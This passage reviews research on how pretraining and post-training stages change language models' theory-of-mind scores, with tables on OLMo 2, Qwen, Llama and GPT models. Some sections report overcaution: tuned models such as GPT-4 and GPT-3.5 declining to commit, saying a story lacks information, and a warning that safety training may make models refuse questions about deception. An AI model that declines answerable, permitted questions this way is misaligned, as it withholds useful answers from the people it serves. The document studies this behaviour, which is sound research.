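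The scoring resembles the log-odds method. The researchers gave each model the rules and the history of the game up to a decision, then compared its probabilities for the possible choices. They correlated these probabilities with people's actual choices and tallied which model in each pair had the higher correlation.

| Game | Base version better | Tuned version better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
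| Persuasion by a seller, 20 rounds | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation over a price | 25 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes, 10 rounds | 81 | 13 |
| Total | 213 | 22 |

These counts come from giving each model its usual format, plain text for base models and chat for tuned ones. The base version still won five times as often when both got plain text, and 5.3 times as often when both got the tuned model's chat format. Format therefore explains part of the advantage, but not why the base version wins more often. Instructions to be selfish, to be fair, or to predict what a person would do did not change the result either.

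Shapira and colleagues report a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that such a lopsided count would arise by chance. They calculated this as if all 235 comparisons were independent, but the same pair can appear under several games, and models from one family resemble each other. They also dropped about half of the 480 possible comparisons, because a model gave too little probability to the permitted choices or because neither version predicted people well. But the base advantage held across families and did not depend on the exact cutoffs, so there is little doubt about the direction of the effect.

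In simpler settings, however, tuned models did better than base models, by 4.1 to 1 at predicting choices in games played only once and by 2.2 to 1 at predicting choices between two lotteries. They were even better in the first round of the longer games, when the players had no history together. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning shifts predictions toward what people ought to do. In the one-shot games, tuned models came closer to the Nash equilibrium, the combination of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone. People's choices in those games also correlate with it (r = 0.62). Over several rounds, people retaliate, return favours and change their minds about an opponent, and the base models predicted this better.

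The scoring method probably doesn't explain why the tuned models did worse elsewhere. Tuned models tend to put nearly all their probability on one option and so lose fine distinctions, but that should also have hurt them in the one-shot games, where they outscored the base models.

These results fit poorly with the cooperative-communication hypothesis. If training on human preferences made a model better at taking another person's perspective, it should help most when two people have been dealing with each other for some time, but tuned models did worse in those cases. Still, the task differs from a false belief test, because a model can predict that a player will refuse a second low offer without representing what the player believes. Sean's story also has one correct answer, which makes it more like the one-shot games, where tuning helped.

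*Position* (2024), a critique of theory-of-mind benchmarks, reports a similar split in Meta's Llama 2 family. The chat versions tended to be worse than the base versions at predicting what a partner would do next, but better at choosing a good response. The paper's explanation is that instruction tuning favours interactive decisions at the expense of predicting what comes next in a sequence. Still, none of the language models performed nearly as well as a simple program that counted how often the partner had made each move and planned accordingly.

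### Harder questions about stories

Comparisons on stories other than the 192 passages also give mixed results. Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, tested open models from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI at three levels of difficulty. The first level covers what a character has noticed or knows, the second a character's psychological state, and the third what one character thinks another is thinking. In some third-level stories, someone hides an inconvenient truth for gain, and the model must take the view of the person deceived. Post-training improved general comprehension but tended to lower accuracy on the harder theory-of-mind tasks.

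This is nearly the opposite of what Steele and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-7B, whose score on second-order beliefs rose from 9% to 94% with instruction tuning. The models and questions differ, and the reasons for failure may too. Aoshima and Akiyama warn that a model may refuse a question that conflicts with its safety training, and stories about deception are likely to prompt such refusals. A refusal lowers a tuned model's score without showing that it misunderstood the characters. Random guessing on a question with two possible answers would get about half right, so the base Qwen model's 9% means it consistently favoured a wrong answer. It may have been reporting the cup's real colour, or what Anna herself believes, instead of what Anna thinks Ben believes.

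## Scores at each stage of training

To find out which phases of training change the scores, Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave the 192-passage test to copies saved during the training of all four OLMo 2 models, which have 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. OLMo 2's developers published thousands of these copies, called checkpoints. Rivière and colleagues gave the same test to checkpoints of the three smaller models and of Pythia, an older family of base models.

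### Pretraining

OLMo 2 learns grammar long before it can answer questions about beliefs. Kouwenhoven and colleagues report that it passed 80% on a broad grammar test after 0.05% of its training tokens, and rose above chance on the belief stories after about 12.5%. The 0.05% is probably a mistake for 0.5%, because they also report that the second milestone took about 25 times as long as the first, and that the first came within 25 billion tokens, or 0.6% of the 7-billion-parameter model's pretraining. Either way, good grammar was not enough to pass the belief test. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on false belief stories got worse as training went on.

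The Pythia models scored at chance at every size from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, but they were trained on only about 300 billion tokens, compared with 3.9 to 5 trillion for the OLMo 2 models that Rivière and colleagues tested. After roughly 300 billion tokens, OLMo 2 7B was only beginning to score reliably above chance, so the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model might have done better with more text. More text was not enough by itself, since the smallest OLMo 2 model was trained on 4 trillion tokens and still scored about 50%. In a regression across both families, larger models did better only if they had also been trained on a lot of text. The two families also differ in data and design, but those differences don't affect the comparison between small and large OLMo 2 models.

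Kouwenhoven and colleagues found the following accuracy at the last checkpoint of pretraining. Each figure is based on 48 passages. The averages in the last row are calculated from their numbers.

| Story and cue | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, implicit cue | 25.0% | 4.2% | 54.2% | 83.3% |
| False belief, explicit cue | 29.2% | 56.2% | 93.8% | 97.9% |
| True belief, implicit cue | 77.1% | 100% | 89.6% | 75.0% |
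| True belief, explicit cue | 75.0% | 68.8% | 18.8% | 35.4% |
| Average | 52% | 57% | 64% | 73% |

The average for the 13-billion-parameter model is

(0.542 + 0.938 + 0.896 + 0.188) / 4 = 0.64,

which looks like a mediocre but respectable score. It hides two opposite errors. When the sentence says "Sean thinks the book is in the", the model nearly always names the box, where the book started. That is right for 45 of the 48 false belief passages and wrong for 39 of the 48 true belief ones. When the sentence says only that Sean goes to get the book, the model leans the other way, toward the basket, and misses almost half of the false belief passages. (One sentence in the paper says that the explicit cue hurts performance on false belief stories, but the table shows it helping at every size.)

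For each cue, the earlier formula, 2 × accuracy − 1, shows how much more often a model names the starting place when Sean missed the move than when he watched it.

| Difference in naming the starting place | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit cue | 2 points | 4 points | 44 points | 58 points |
| Explicit cue | 4 points | 25 points | 13 points | 33 points |

The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, hardly responds to what Sean knows. Its perfect score on true belief stories with the implicit cue is little evidence that it tracks his beliefs, because it named the book's current location in 94 of the 96 passages with that cue. The 13-billion-parameter model's answers depend far more on what Sean saw than the smaller model's do, even though its accuracy on false belief stories is much lower with the implicit cue than with the explicit one.

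The largest model provides the best evidence that pretraining can produce much of the ability. It scored 73%, about seven tenths of the way from chance to the human score of 82.7%, and its pretraining included no dedicated instruction data. Post-training starts from a model whose predictions already depend on what a character saw.

Some evidence also links social reasoning to particular kinds of pretraining text. HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026) sorted documents from OLMo 3 7B's training data into 576 combinations of topic and format, and estimated how much each influenced the model's scores. Unlearning influential documents on topics such as literature lowered the model's SocialIQa score more than unlearning random documents from the same topics. Fiction could plausibly teach a model about motives and reactions, which SocialIQa covers, but the result does not extend directly to false beliefs.

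### Questions about the other character

A model that tracks who knows what should also recognize that Anna knows where the book is, because she moved it. Rivière and colleagues tested this by replacing the main character's name in the last sentence of each passage with the name of the person who moved the object. At the end of pretraining, OLMo 2 13B often got this wrong. Given "Anna thinks the book is in the", it tended to prefer the box. It did so also when Sean had missed the move, as if Anna didn't know about it either.

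In their regression, the explicit cue multiplies the odds of the wrong place by about nine (a change of 3.19 in the base-2 log-odds), and Sean's absence multiplies them by about two and a half (a change of 1.35). The only other model with the same pattern of errors was the smallest Pythia model, which has about a thousandth as many parameters. Some of the 94% on false belief stories with the explicit cue therefore reflects a tendency to name the starting place after "thinks", regardless of who is thinking.

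Rivière and colleagues added four kinds of factual question to each passage: where the object was at the start, where it was at the end, who put it in the first location and who moved it to the second. Accuracy on both locations and on who moved the object generally rose earlier in pretraining than accuracy on beliefs, and ended higher. One would expect this order if tracking a scene comes before tracking beliefs about it. But when asked who had put the object in its first location, the model kept naming the person who moved it later, and rewording the question did not help.

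A base model can predict where Sean will look without having a coherent record of who did what. Pretraining seems to produce several partly separate skills, which post-training has to build on.

### Mid-training and the instruction data in base models

The released base versions of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 have been through mid-training, so they have learned from more than ordinary text. Walsh and colleagues report that instructions with answers from the FLAN collection made up 16.6% of the 50-billion-token mid-training mixture for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The larger OLMo 2 models had several mid-training runs, which the developers averaged. FLAN's share was 16.7% in the shorter runs and 11.3% in the longest. Questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums added about 2% more.

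Each mid-training run of the 7-billion-parameter model used half of the FLAN collection, or about 28 million documents. That is roughly 30 times the 939,104 prompts used in the later supervised fine-tuning. The web pages in the mixture were not a neutral sample, because the developers chose them partly with a classifier whose examples of good text came from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and from a set of instruction demonstrations.

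Pretraining and instruction tuning are even harder to separate in OLMo 3 than in OLMo 2. Ettinger and colleagues report that FLAN made up 5.0% of OLMo 3's 100-billion-token mid-training mixture, and Tulu 3's supervised fine-tuning data another 1.1%. OLMo 2 was fine-tuned on an adapted version of the same Tulu 3 collection, so an OLMo 3 base model has already trained on material that OLMo 2 used in post-training. Comparing an OLMo 3 base model with its instruct version shows what further tuning adds, but may understate the total contribution of instruction data.

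This early instruction data seems to have little effect on false belief scores. Kouwenhoven and colleagues saw no clear difference between the start and end of OLMo 2's mid-training on a strict score, which counts an answer as correct only if the model gets the same story right with both cues. But the same phase raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on DROP, a reading comprehension test, from 40.7 to 60.8, and its score on school mathematics problems from 24.1 to 67.5. If base models struggled mainly with reading the story or recognising a question, a phase that helped this much with both should have raised their false belief scores too.

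Trott and colleagues found that the released base version of OLMo 2 13B scored in the mid-seventies, about ten points above its 64% average at the end of pretraining, which does not fit easily with the other results. Mid-training, which comes between the two measurements, might account for the gain, although a change that large should probably have shown up in the strict scores. The two teams' slightly different scoring methods could also contribute. Scoring the last pretraining checkpoint and the released base model with both methods would settle the question. Until then, the last pretraining checkpoint is the safer measure of what models can learn from ordinary text.

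### Supervised fine-tuning and DPO

In both studies, post-training with SFT and DPO brought the clearest gains on false belief stories. Rivière and colleagues report a marked improvement in the 13-billion-parameter model on false belief stories with the implicit cue. With the explicit cue, its accuracy hardly changed from one stage to the next. Kouwenhoven and colleagues report that SFT and DPO helped the smaller models somewhat on false belief stories and helped the largest one least, since it already answered 83% and 98% of them correctly. Both teams describe these changes from charts and do not test each step separately, so it is unclear precisely how much SFT and DPO each contributed.

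Two papers report different scores for the 13-billion-parameter model before instruction tuning because they used different checkpoints. On false belief stories with the implicit cue, Kouwenhoven and colleagues report 54% (26 of 48 passages), which is no better than chance. Rivière and colleagues report 29.5% and describe the model as systematically below chance, but their figure is an average over all the checkpoints they sampled. They spaced these logarithmically, which gives extra weight to early training. They also note that accuracy was slightly above chance by the final checkpoint, in line with the 54%. The two papers scored the model slightly differently, but the choice of checkpoint is enough to explain the gap.

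The improvement therefore starts from about 50%, so the model was not recovering from a strong bias toward the wrong answer. If post-training had only made the model favor the starting place, accuracy on the matching true belief stories would have fallen, but Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that post-training had little effect on it at this size. The 13-billion-parameter model seems to have learned to use Sean's knowledge better, at least when the sentence does not contain "thinks". This is the best stage-by-stage evidence that tuning strengthens the ability.

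Results for the 1-billion-parameter model, at the other end of the size range, suggest the opposite. Its true belief accuracy with the implicit cue fell considerably after post-training. Before post-training, the model named the current location about three quarters of the time, whatever Sean saw. Such a model can improve on false belief stories simply by naming that location less often, and the fall on true belief stories suggests that this happened.

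True belief accuracy dropped most in the 32-billion-parameter model. Since its false belief accuracy barely moved, its overall score must have fallen too. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that a model this large may have learned the general form of the false belief test and may treat any similar story as a case of mistaken belief. After pretraining, its true belief accuracy was already lower than the 7-billion-parameter model's with both cues, which is consistent with this explanation. It is less clear why tuning would strengthen the tendency. The developers also used slightly different fine-tuning data for the 1- and 32-billion-parameter models than for the other two, so size may not be the only reason the models differ.

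Little in the tuning data was obviously about false beliefs. For the DPO stage, Walsh and colleagues had GPT-4o rate answers from a pool of 20 models for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. The cooperative-communication hypothesis fits the gain at 13 billion parameters but not the drops at 1 and 32 billion.

### Reinforcement learning

Walsh and colleagues finished OLMo 2's post-training with reinforcement learning on school and competition mathematics and on prompts with precise constraints. They repeated this phase twice for the 13-billion-parameter model because its mathematics scores were lower than expected after the first round. The model's accuracy on the school problems rose from 82.3% after DPO to 87.4% at the end.

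Neither study reports a further gain on false belief stories from reinforcement learning. This agrees with the prediction that dialogue and preferences should help more than mathematics, but the evidence is weak. Reinforcement learning came after SFT and DPO had already had their effect, and it was short, with at most 200,000 practice answers per round at this size. The false belief test also measures only the probability of the next word. De Haan and colleagues attribute the robustness of reasoning-tuned models to reinforcement learning of this type, but those models could reason before answering.

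### Implied meaning at each stage

Tuning brought larger and more consistent gains on the test by Yu and colleagues, in which a model explains two replies to the same remark. They tested six models after pretraining, SFT and DPO, along with four Qwen 3 base models, for a total of 22 versions. GPT-4o wrote both the replies and the reference answers. Three of the researchers checked all 1,298 pairs of replies and kept the 650 that all three approved. They used each pair in both orders, which gave 1,300 items.

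The prompt included a short introduction and examples of how an assistant answers general questions. Without these, the base models might have continued the conversation instead of explaining it. The examples did not show how to analyse a speaker's intentions. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the explanation from the later stage.

| Model | SFT preferred to base | DPO preferred to SFT | DPO preferred to base |
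|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, 7B (1B active) | 68% | 55% | 80% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73% | 80% | 89% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 72% | 77% | about 90% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 43% | 92% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 68% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 90% | 89% |

The DPO versions won every comparison. The SFT versions beat the base versions in five of the six models, but by a smaller margin in the two largest, so most of the gain in those two came from preference training. Explanations from the SFT versions won mainly because they identified the speaker's goal, while those from the DPO versions also won more often for their awareness of social roles and politeness.

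The gains are much larger than on the false belief stories, but part of the difference may come from the models writing more clearly after post-training, which cannot affect the one-word completions used for those stories. The Allen Institute for AI did the post-training for all six models, including those built on Llama, so the results in the table are closer to six trials of one recipe than to six independent tests.

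Yu and colleagues also repeated the test by Ruis and colleagues in which a model must decide whether a reply such as "I have to work" means yes or no. Without examples in the prompt, the original GPT-3 base model had scored 57.7% and its instruction-tuned version 72.3%. The newer base models did far better than the old one:

| Base model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 63.8% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 67.3% |
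| Qwen 3 4B | 69.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 71.7% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 70.5% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 75.5% |

Yu and colleagues credit better pretraining. They point out that even small Qwen 3 models do well after 36 trillion tokens, and that the 1.7-billion-parameter one outscored OLMo 2 7B on their own test, 6.48 to 6.13 out of ten. More and better text may well be the main reason a 7-billion-parameter base model now matches the instruction-tuned GPT-3. But the OLMo 2 base models had also finished mid-training, a stage GPT-3 never had, which included millions of instructions and answers. This instruction tuning may be part of the reason too. Running the same test on OLMo 2's last pretraining checkpoints would show how much it contributed.

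## Whether base models lack the ability or fail to show it

A base model that does badly on a theory-of-mind test may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but not use it with that prompt. If it lacks the ability, post-training has to create it. If it has the ability, post-training may only make the model use it without special prompting. Most of the gains from tuning described so far could have either explanation.

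Psychologists have the same problem when they test children. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, note that infants of six to nine months look at an object when somebody names it, well before they can say the word. A test that required speech would miss what they know. Hu and colleagues point out that young children who fail harder theory-of-mind tasks have shown some of the ability on similar but easier ones.

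Elicitation means bringing out an ability that a language model already has by changing its prompt but not its weights. If one fixed prompt raises a model's score from 10% to 100% on 200 different questions, the answers cannot all have come from the prompt. But the prompt might supply a rule for finding them, or the questions might allow a shortcut, such as copying the only colour in the story or the last one mentioned. A higher score is good evidence of a hidden ability only if the test blocks these shortcuts. Continued failure is less informative, because an untried prompt might work better.

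### Formats that hide what a model knows

A model may fail a question only because it cannot handle the format. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of measuring what a model knows about language. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English grammar should give "are" a higher probability than "is". A researcher can read the two probabilities directly, or can show the model the phrase and ask which word is most likely to come next. Across four tasks on word prediction, plausibility and grammar, reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave the better score. The two measures also agreed less when the task and the question were less like plain next-word prediction.

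Hu and Levy conclude that failing such a question does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge. They suggest treating the probabilities as the model's competence, or knowledge, and its responses to prompts as its performance. Roni Katzir, whom they cite, rejects the distinction. He argues that a person who makes a grammatical slip can correct it with more time, but extra time does not help a model, so its errors directly reflect its competence. Hu and Levy counter with evidence that models do correct errors when the prompt includes examples or lets them reason before answering.

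All six models in that study were tuned, so it cannot show whether base models lose more from an awkward format. Hu and Frank tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and compared a harder format with an easier one on each of four tasks. For two of the tasks, the model either wrote its own answer or the researchers compared the probabilities of a few given answers. For the other two, the model either answered a question about a text or the researchers read off the probability of the text itself. On most of the tasks they measured the cost of the harder format as

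demand gap = log[p / (1 − p)] − log[q / (1 − q)],

where p is the accuracy with the easier format and q the accuracy with the harder one. Suppose that a small model scores 70% and 30%, and a large one 90% and 80% (invented figures). The gaps are then 1.69 and 0.81, so the harder format costs the small model about twice as much.

The actual results followed this pattern on three of the four tasks, where the gap was reliably smaller in larger models. The exception was a set of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, such as working out the price of a coat when a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. Hu and Frank also tested ten checkpoints of an early 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on two of the tasks. The model showed the ability earlier in training when tested in the easier format, so using only the harder format would have made it seem to learn these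 skills later than it did.

None of the tasks involves theory of mind, but the same problem could explain why the base model PaLM did little better than chance at judging simple facts as true or false. PaLM was far larger than any model Hu and Frank tested, so an awkward format can sometimes lower even a large model's scores. The format is a much less likely explanation for low scores on the 192-passage test, where the model only has to continue a sentence.

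### Second-order belief in base models

Steele and colleagues also gave base models sentences to complete, and the models still failed. One item begins "Ben thinks the cup is blue. Anna knows the cup is actually red." The correct completion of "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is..." is "blue".

Each item mentions two colours, so a model cannot pass by copying the only one available. The researchers also randomly varied the order of the two statements and compared accuracy between the orders. A large difference, which they call an order gap, means the model is responding to position instead of belief. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 94% on a version with only one colour but 28% on the version with two, where choosing between the colours at random would score 50%.

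Base models failed at every size tested, up to 32 billion parameters. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B, for example, scored 9%, while its tuned version scored 94%. Size mattered too. Steele and colleagues report that tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged 91%, while those with 3 billion averaged only 36%.

Steele and colleagues interpret the 9% as a pull toward reality, because base models also tend to name the true colour when the sentence is just "The cup is...". But a model that ignored the words "Ben thinks" and reported Anna's own belief would make the same error.

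Steele and colleagues report that the tuned model reached 94% only in the chat format, and scored near chance when it had to complete the plain sentence. Tuning therefore seems to raise the score on the same unfinished sentence from 9% to roughly 50%. The rest of the gain appears only in the format the tuned model was trained on.

They next tried to raise the base models' scores with better prompts.

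| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B base | Qwen2.5-14B base |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence to complete | 9% | no better than chance |
| With solved examples | 11% | 37%, depending on the order |
| With the two steps only | 99% | 100% |
| Full step-by-step prompt | 100% | 100% |

Solved examples did not help. The smaller model scored 11% and the larger one 37%, both below chance, and the larger model's answers depended on the order of the statements. The step-by-step prompt leads the model through what Ben believes, then through what Anna thinks Ben believes. With this prompt, both models were right every time, whichever statement came first.

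The same weights produced both 9% and 100%, so it is hard to argue that the base models had no basis for answering a second-order question. Solved examples show the format of a task as well as any prompt can, so they should have been enough if the base models had only needed to learn what kind of answer to give.

### Whether the prompt does the reasoning

One objection to step-by-step prompts is that they do the hardest part of the task for the model. A second-order question is difficult because it involves one belief inside another. A prompt that separates the two beliefs makes each step much closer to a first-order question, so scoring the answer as correct credits the model with a plan that the researchers supplied.

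Steele and colleagues answer with the minimal version in the third row of the table. It gives the two steps but no rule for choosing between the colours, and the scores hardly change. They conclude that the base models combine the steps themselves when cued, rather than merely following a stated rule. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether base models can do this without such a guide.

The reply deals with only part of the objection, because even the minimal prompt tells the model to start with Ben. In this item, Ben's belief is also the final answer, since Anna is assumed to know what Ben thinks. A model that reaches "blue" in the first step can therefore pass by repeating it in the second, a kind of copying that the two-colour design was meant to prevent. The paper does not print the wording of either prompt, so it is unclear whether the model works out the first step itself.

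A stricter test would make Anna wrong about what Ben believes. For example, Ben might think a red cup is blue but convince Anna that he thinks it is green. The first step would then give "blue" and the second "green", so repeating the first answer would fail. Steele and colleagues did use a three-colour item about deception, in which the nested belief differs from the first-order one. The 14-billion-parameter base model could answer it correctly after seeing some solved examples. The researchers also report that base models scored 96% on nested beliefs that the text states directly. Both results suggest that a base model can distinguish such beliefs, though reading a stated belief is easier than working one out.

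The evidence is also narrow. The step-by-step scores come from two sizes of one model family, and Steele and colleagues describe their second-order results as preliminary. They report no step-by-step scores for base models on their second set of stories, in which a character moves an object while another is away. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a tuned model, scored 88% on the colours but between 57% and 65% on the locations, where it mostly guessed by position. Qwen2.5-7B Instruct scored 97%. A base model that does well on the colours with help might also do worse on the locations.

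"Ability" can reasonably mean two things here. If it means reaching the answer when somebody lays out the steps, the base models have it. If it means noticing without help that the question has two steps, the base models have not shown it, but the tuned model has, at least in a chat. In the terms Vergara-Browne and colleagues use for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the base model needs only a short program to do this task, and here a prompt is enough.

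### Keeping belief apart from reality

The first-order results are stronger evidence of hidden ability, because solved examples work without a step-by-step prompt. In this task the model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." It then completes either "Anna thinks the cup is..." or "In fact the cup is...". To do well on both, it has to keep the two colours apart and choose the one that fits the sentence.

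Without examples, base models tended to name the colour mentioned last. Four solved examples raised the 7-billion-parameter base model's score to 95%, and scores across models ranged from 95% to 100%. The examples used different verbs and sentence patterns from the test items, so a model could not pass by learning to copy the answer from a particular kind of clause.

The 95% figure is probably somewhat optimistic. The paper reports 82% elsewhere for the same model's answers about belief, and the 7-billion-parameter models met the researchers' accuracy standard on only one of five samples of items. The 14-billion-parameter model met it on all five, so the general finding seems to hold at that size.

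After seeing the same examples, the 3-billion-parameter base model instead adopted a strategy that depended on the order of the statements, and its answers about belief got worse. Examples did help it on another task, in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna paint it. The task is to name the colour Carol thinks the cup is.

Without examples, the model scored 87% on Carol's belief, but its accuracy was 28 points higher when the painter Carol saw went last than when that painter went first, which works out to almost 100% versus about 73%. With four examples it again scored 87%, but the order no longer mattered, so only this second result is good evidence that the model used what Carol saw.

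Steele and colleagues conclude that the small model has a hidden ability to work out a character's belief from what the character saw, but lacks the ability to separate that belief from reality. The first conclusion fits the evidence well. The second is less certain because it rests on the failure of only one kind of prompt, solved examples. Solved examples also failed on second-order belief, but a step-by-step prompt then succeeded. Steele and colleagues do not report trying the step-by-step prompt on the 3-billion-parameter model.

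Steele and colleagues argue that, in the larger models, tuning changes what a model shows on first-order tasks but not what it represents. They base this partly on measurements of internal states. The claim's scope is limited because the text in the conflict task states Anna's belief outright. Matching "Anna thinks" with "Anna believes" is much simpler than predicting where Sean will look for his book, and Steele and colleagues say that none of their items tests whether a model can predict actions.

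### Early prompting experiments with GPT models

Researchers had been trying to draw out theory of mind with prompts since the first wave of studies. In *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting*, Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey (2023) tested four OpenAI models on 16 short stories, with 20 attempts at each. In one story, Sarah leaves her shoes under her dress and goes shopping. Her sister borrows them and puts them back under the bed. The question is whether Sarah, when she gets ready for a dance, assumes the shoes are under her dress.

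The researchers tried adding the instruction "Let's think step by step", two solved examples with the reasoning written out, or both. Using both worked best. In one of the examples, Ian eats Anne's lasagna while she is out and fills the dish with spaghetti. The solution explains that Anne was not there, so she does not think the dish contains spaghetti. Except for GPT-4's, the scores for the question alone are calculated from the differences the researchers report.

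| Model | Post-training | Question alone | Examples and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | SFT | about 68% | no improvement |
| text-davinci-003 | SFT and RLHF | about 63% | 83% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | SFT and RLHF, for dialogue | about 50% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | RLHF, details undisclosed | 79% | 100% |
| People | – | 87% | – |

Reasoning in steps seems to have helped the models by itself, and the prompts probably did not work by teaching them a pattern for false belief stories. The researchers retested the stories that text-davinci-003 or GPT-4 had got wrong, six for one model and four for the other, using examples in the prompts that had nothing to do with beliefs. Accuracy still rose, though ten cases are too few to say how much reasoning in steps helped.

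The three models with RLHF improved and the one without it, text-davinci-002, did not, so Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey suggest that RLHF may enable a model to benefit from such prompts. However, that is only one model without RLHF, and it had also been tuned. In later results, Qwen base models went from failure to near-perfect scores with a step-by-step prompt, so RLHF is not necessary. This improvement may have required better pretraining than text-davinci-002 had. Qwen's training text may also have included many worked solutions and instructions, as OLMo 2's did in mid-training.

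In the same table, GPT-3.5-turbo scored lowest of the four models on the plain question and second highest with help. Without help, it seldom claimed that Sarah knew where her shoes were. More often it replied that the story did not give enough information, which the researchers marked as wrong. They suspect that OpenAI's training had made the model more cautious. If so, tuning can either help a model show an ability it has or keep it from doing so.

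### When a tuned model will not commit

The clearest case of a model failing to show an ability, rather than lacking it, comes from a faux pas test. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2 on several kinds of task. GPT-4 matched or exceeded people on false beliefs, irony, hints and the Strange Stories, but did clearly worse than people on faux pas.

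In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. GPT-4 correctly said that the remark would hurt Jill. The researchers then asked whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new. The expected answer is no, but GPT-4 often replied that the story did not make this clear. The two GPT models made the opposite mistake, saying that the speaker had known, in only two of 349 responses.

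Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations for GPT-4's incorrect answers. It might have failed to infer what Lisa knew, considered the right answer but been unable to rank it above the alternatives, or judged that answer the most likely but not committed to it. When they instead asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered every question correctly, which supports the third explanation. GPT-3.5 also improved greatly, but it failed to recognise the faux pas in about 9% of cases.

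Every story behind this result contained a faux pas, so a model could get full marks by always answering "more likely that she didn't know". The researchers therefore wrote six new stories in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, that the speaker did know, or neither. GPT-4's answers shifted in the right direction in the first two versions. It was unsure most often in the neutral version, in 42 of 90 answers, compared with 6 when the remark suggested ignorance and 17 when it suggested knowledge.

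Llama 2 had the opposite problem. It had outscored people on the original faux pas test, with perfect scores in all but one session, but on the new stories its answers about what the speaker knew did not differ reliably between the neutral version and the version that implied knowledge. The same bias appears in how often each model said that someone in the story had said something they shouldn't have.

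| Version of the story | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faux pas | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral | 19% | 15% | 71% | 100% |
| Speaker probably knew | 30% | 28% | 88% | 100% |

Llama 2 therefore scored high on the original test at least partly because it tended to assume ignorance, while GPT-4 scored low because it was cautious. Ranking the models on this ability by their original scores would have put them in the wrong order.

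Nothing in the story establishes what Lisa knew, so GPT-4's answer was not really an error of reasoning. It counts as wrong because most people are willing to infer what she knew. Strachan and colleagues attribute GPT-4's caution to OpenAI's measures to keep it from making up facts. This is plausible, but they had no base version of GPT-4 to test it on. The models date from 2023, and developers have since changed how they train models.

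More recent work shows some signs of the same problem. Aoshima and Akiyama warned in 2025 that safety training may lead models to refuse questions about deception. In the 2026 result, the tuned Qwen model's skill with second-order beliefs almost disappeared outside the chat format, so tuning had made its good performance depend on that format rather than making the model cautious.

A model may also show an ability in its answer to one question and not use it for the next. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) built SimpleToM, a set of everyday stories that tests whether a model can infer a character's mental state, and then whether it can use that knowledge to predict what the character will do or judge what they did. If a model gets the mental state right and the behaviour wrong, it has recognised the belief but failed to apply it.

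Log-odds scoring prevents one of these failures because it compares only the probabilities of "box" and "basket", so a tuned model cannot answer "it is unclear" even if it otherwise would. Comparisons on the 192-passage test are therefore unlikely to underrate tuned models for giving noncommittal answers.

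## What tuning changes inside the model

Base models answer some questions correctly only when given a better prompt, so answers alone can't show whether tuning adds an ability or makes an existing one easier to use. Some researchers have therefore examined the hidden states that each layer produces. If a base model's hidden states already encode a character's beliefs in the same form as the tuned model's, tuning probably reuses something the model learned in pretraining.

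### Reading a belief with a probe

A probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states. The researcher runs many stories through a model, saves the hidden state h at one token of each, and fits weights w and a constant b so that

P(statement is true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

agrees with the known labels. The model itself does not change. If the probe is accurate on new stories, the hidden state must contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

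Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) used stories from the BigToM collection in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. A statement about the pitcher follows. One probe predicts whether the statement matches Noor's belief, and another predicts whether it matches the facts.

| What Noor sees | Statement | Matches Noor's belief | Matches the facts |
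|---|---|---|---|
| The swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | yes | yes |
| The swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | no | no |
| Nothing | The pitcher contains almond milk | no | yes |
| Nothing | The pitcher contains oat milk | yes | no |

Whether the statement matches the facts depends only on which milk it names, but whether it matches Noor's belief also depends on what she saw. Suppose a hidden state held these two pieces of information separately and the four cases were equally common. A probe for Noor's belief would then score 50%, because neither piece helps by itself and a weighted sum cannot combine them correctly. A higher score suggests that the model has already combined them.

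The researchers trained separate probes for each layer of 12 models. Six were the base and chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The others were five Pythia base models and one Pythia model with supervised fine-tuning. Probes for the facts were close to perfect everywhere, and even the Pythia model with 70 million parameters reached 95%. Probes for Noor's belief were less accurate and worked only in the middle layers, reaching about 80% in the 13-billion Llama 2 base model and 60% in the largest Pythia.

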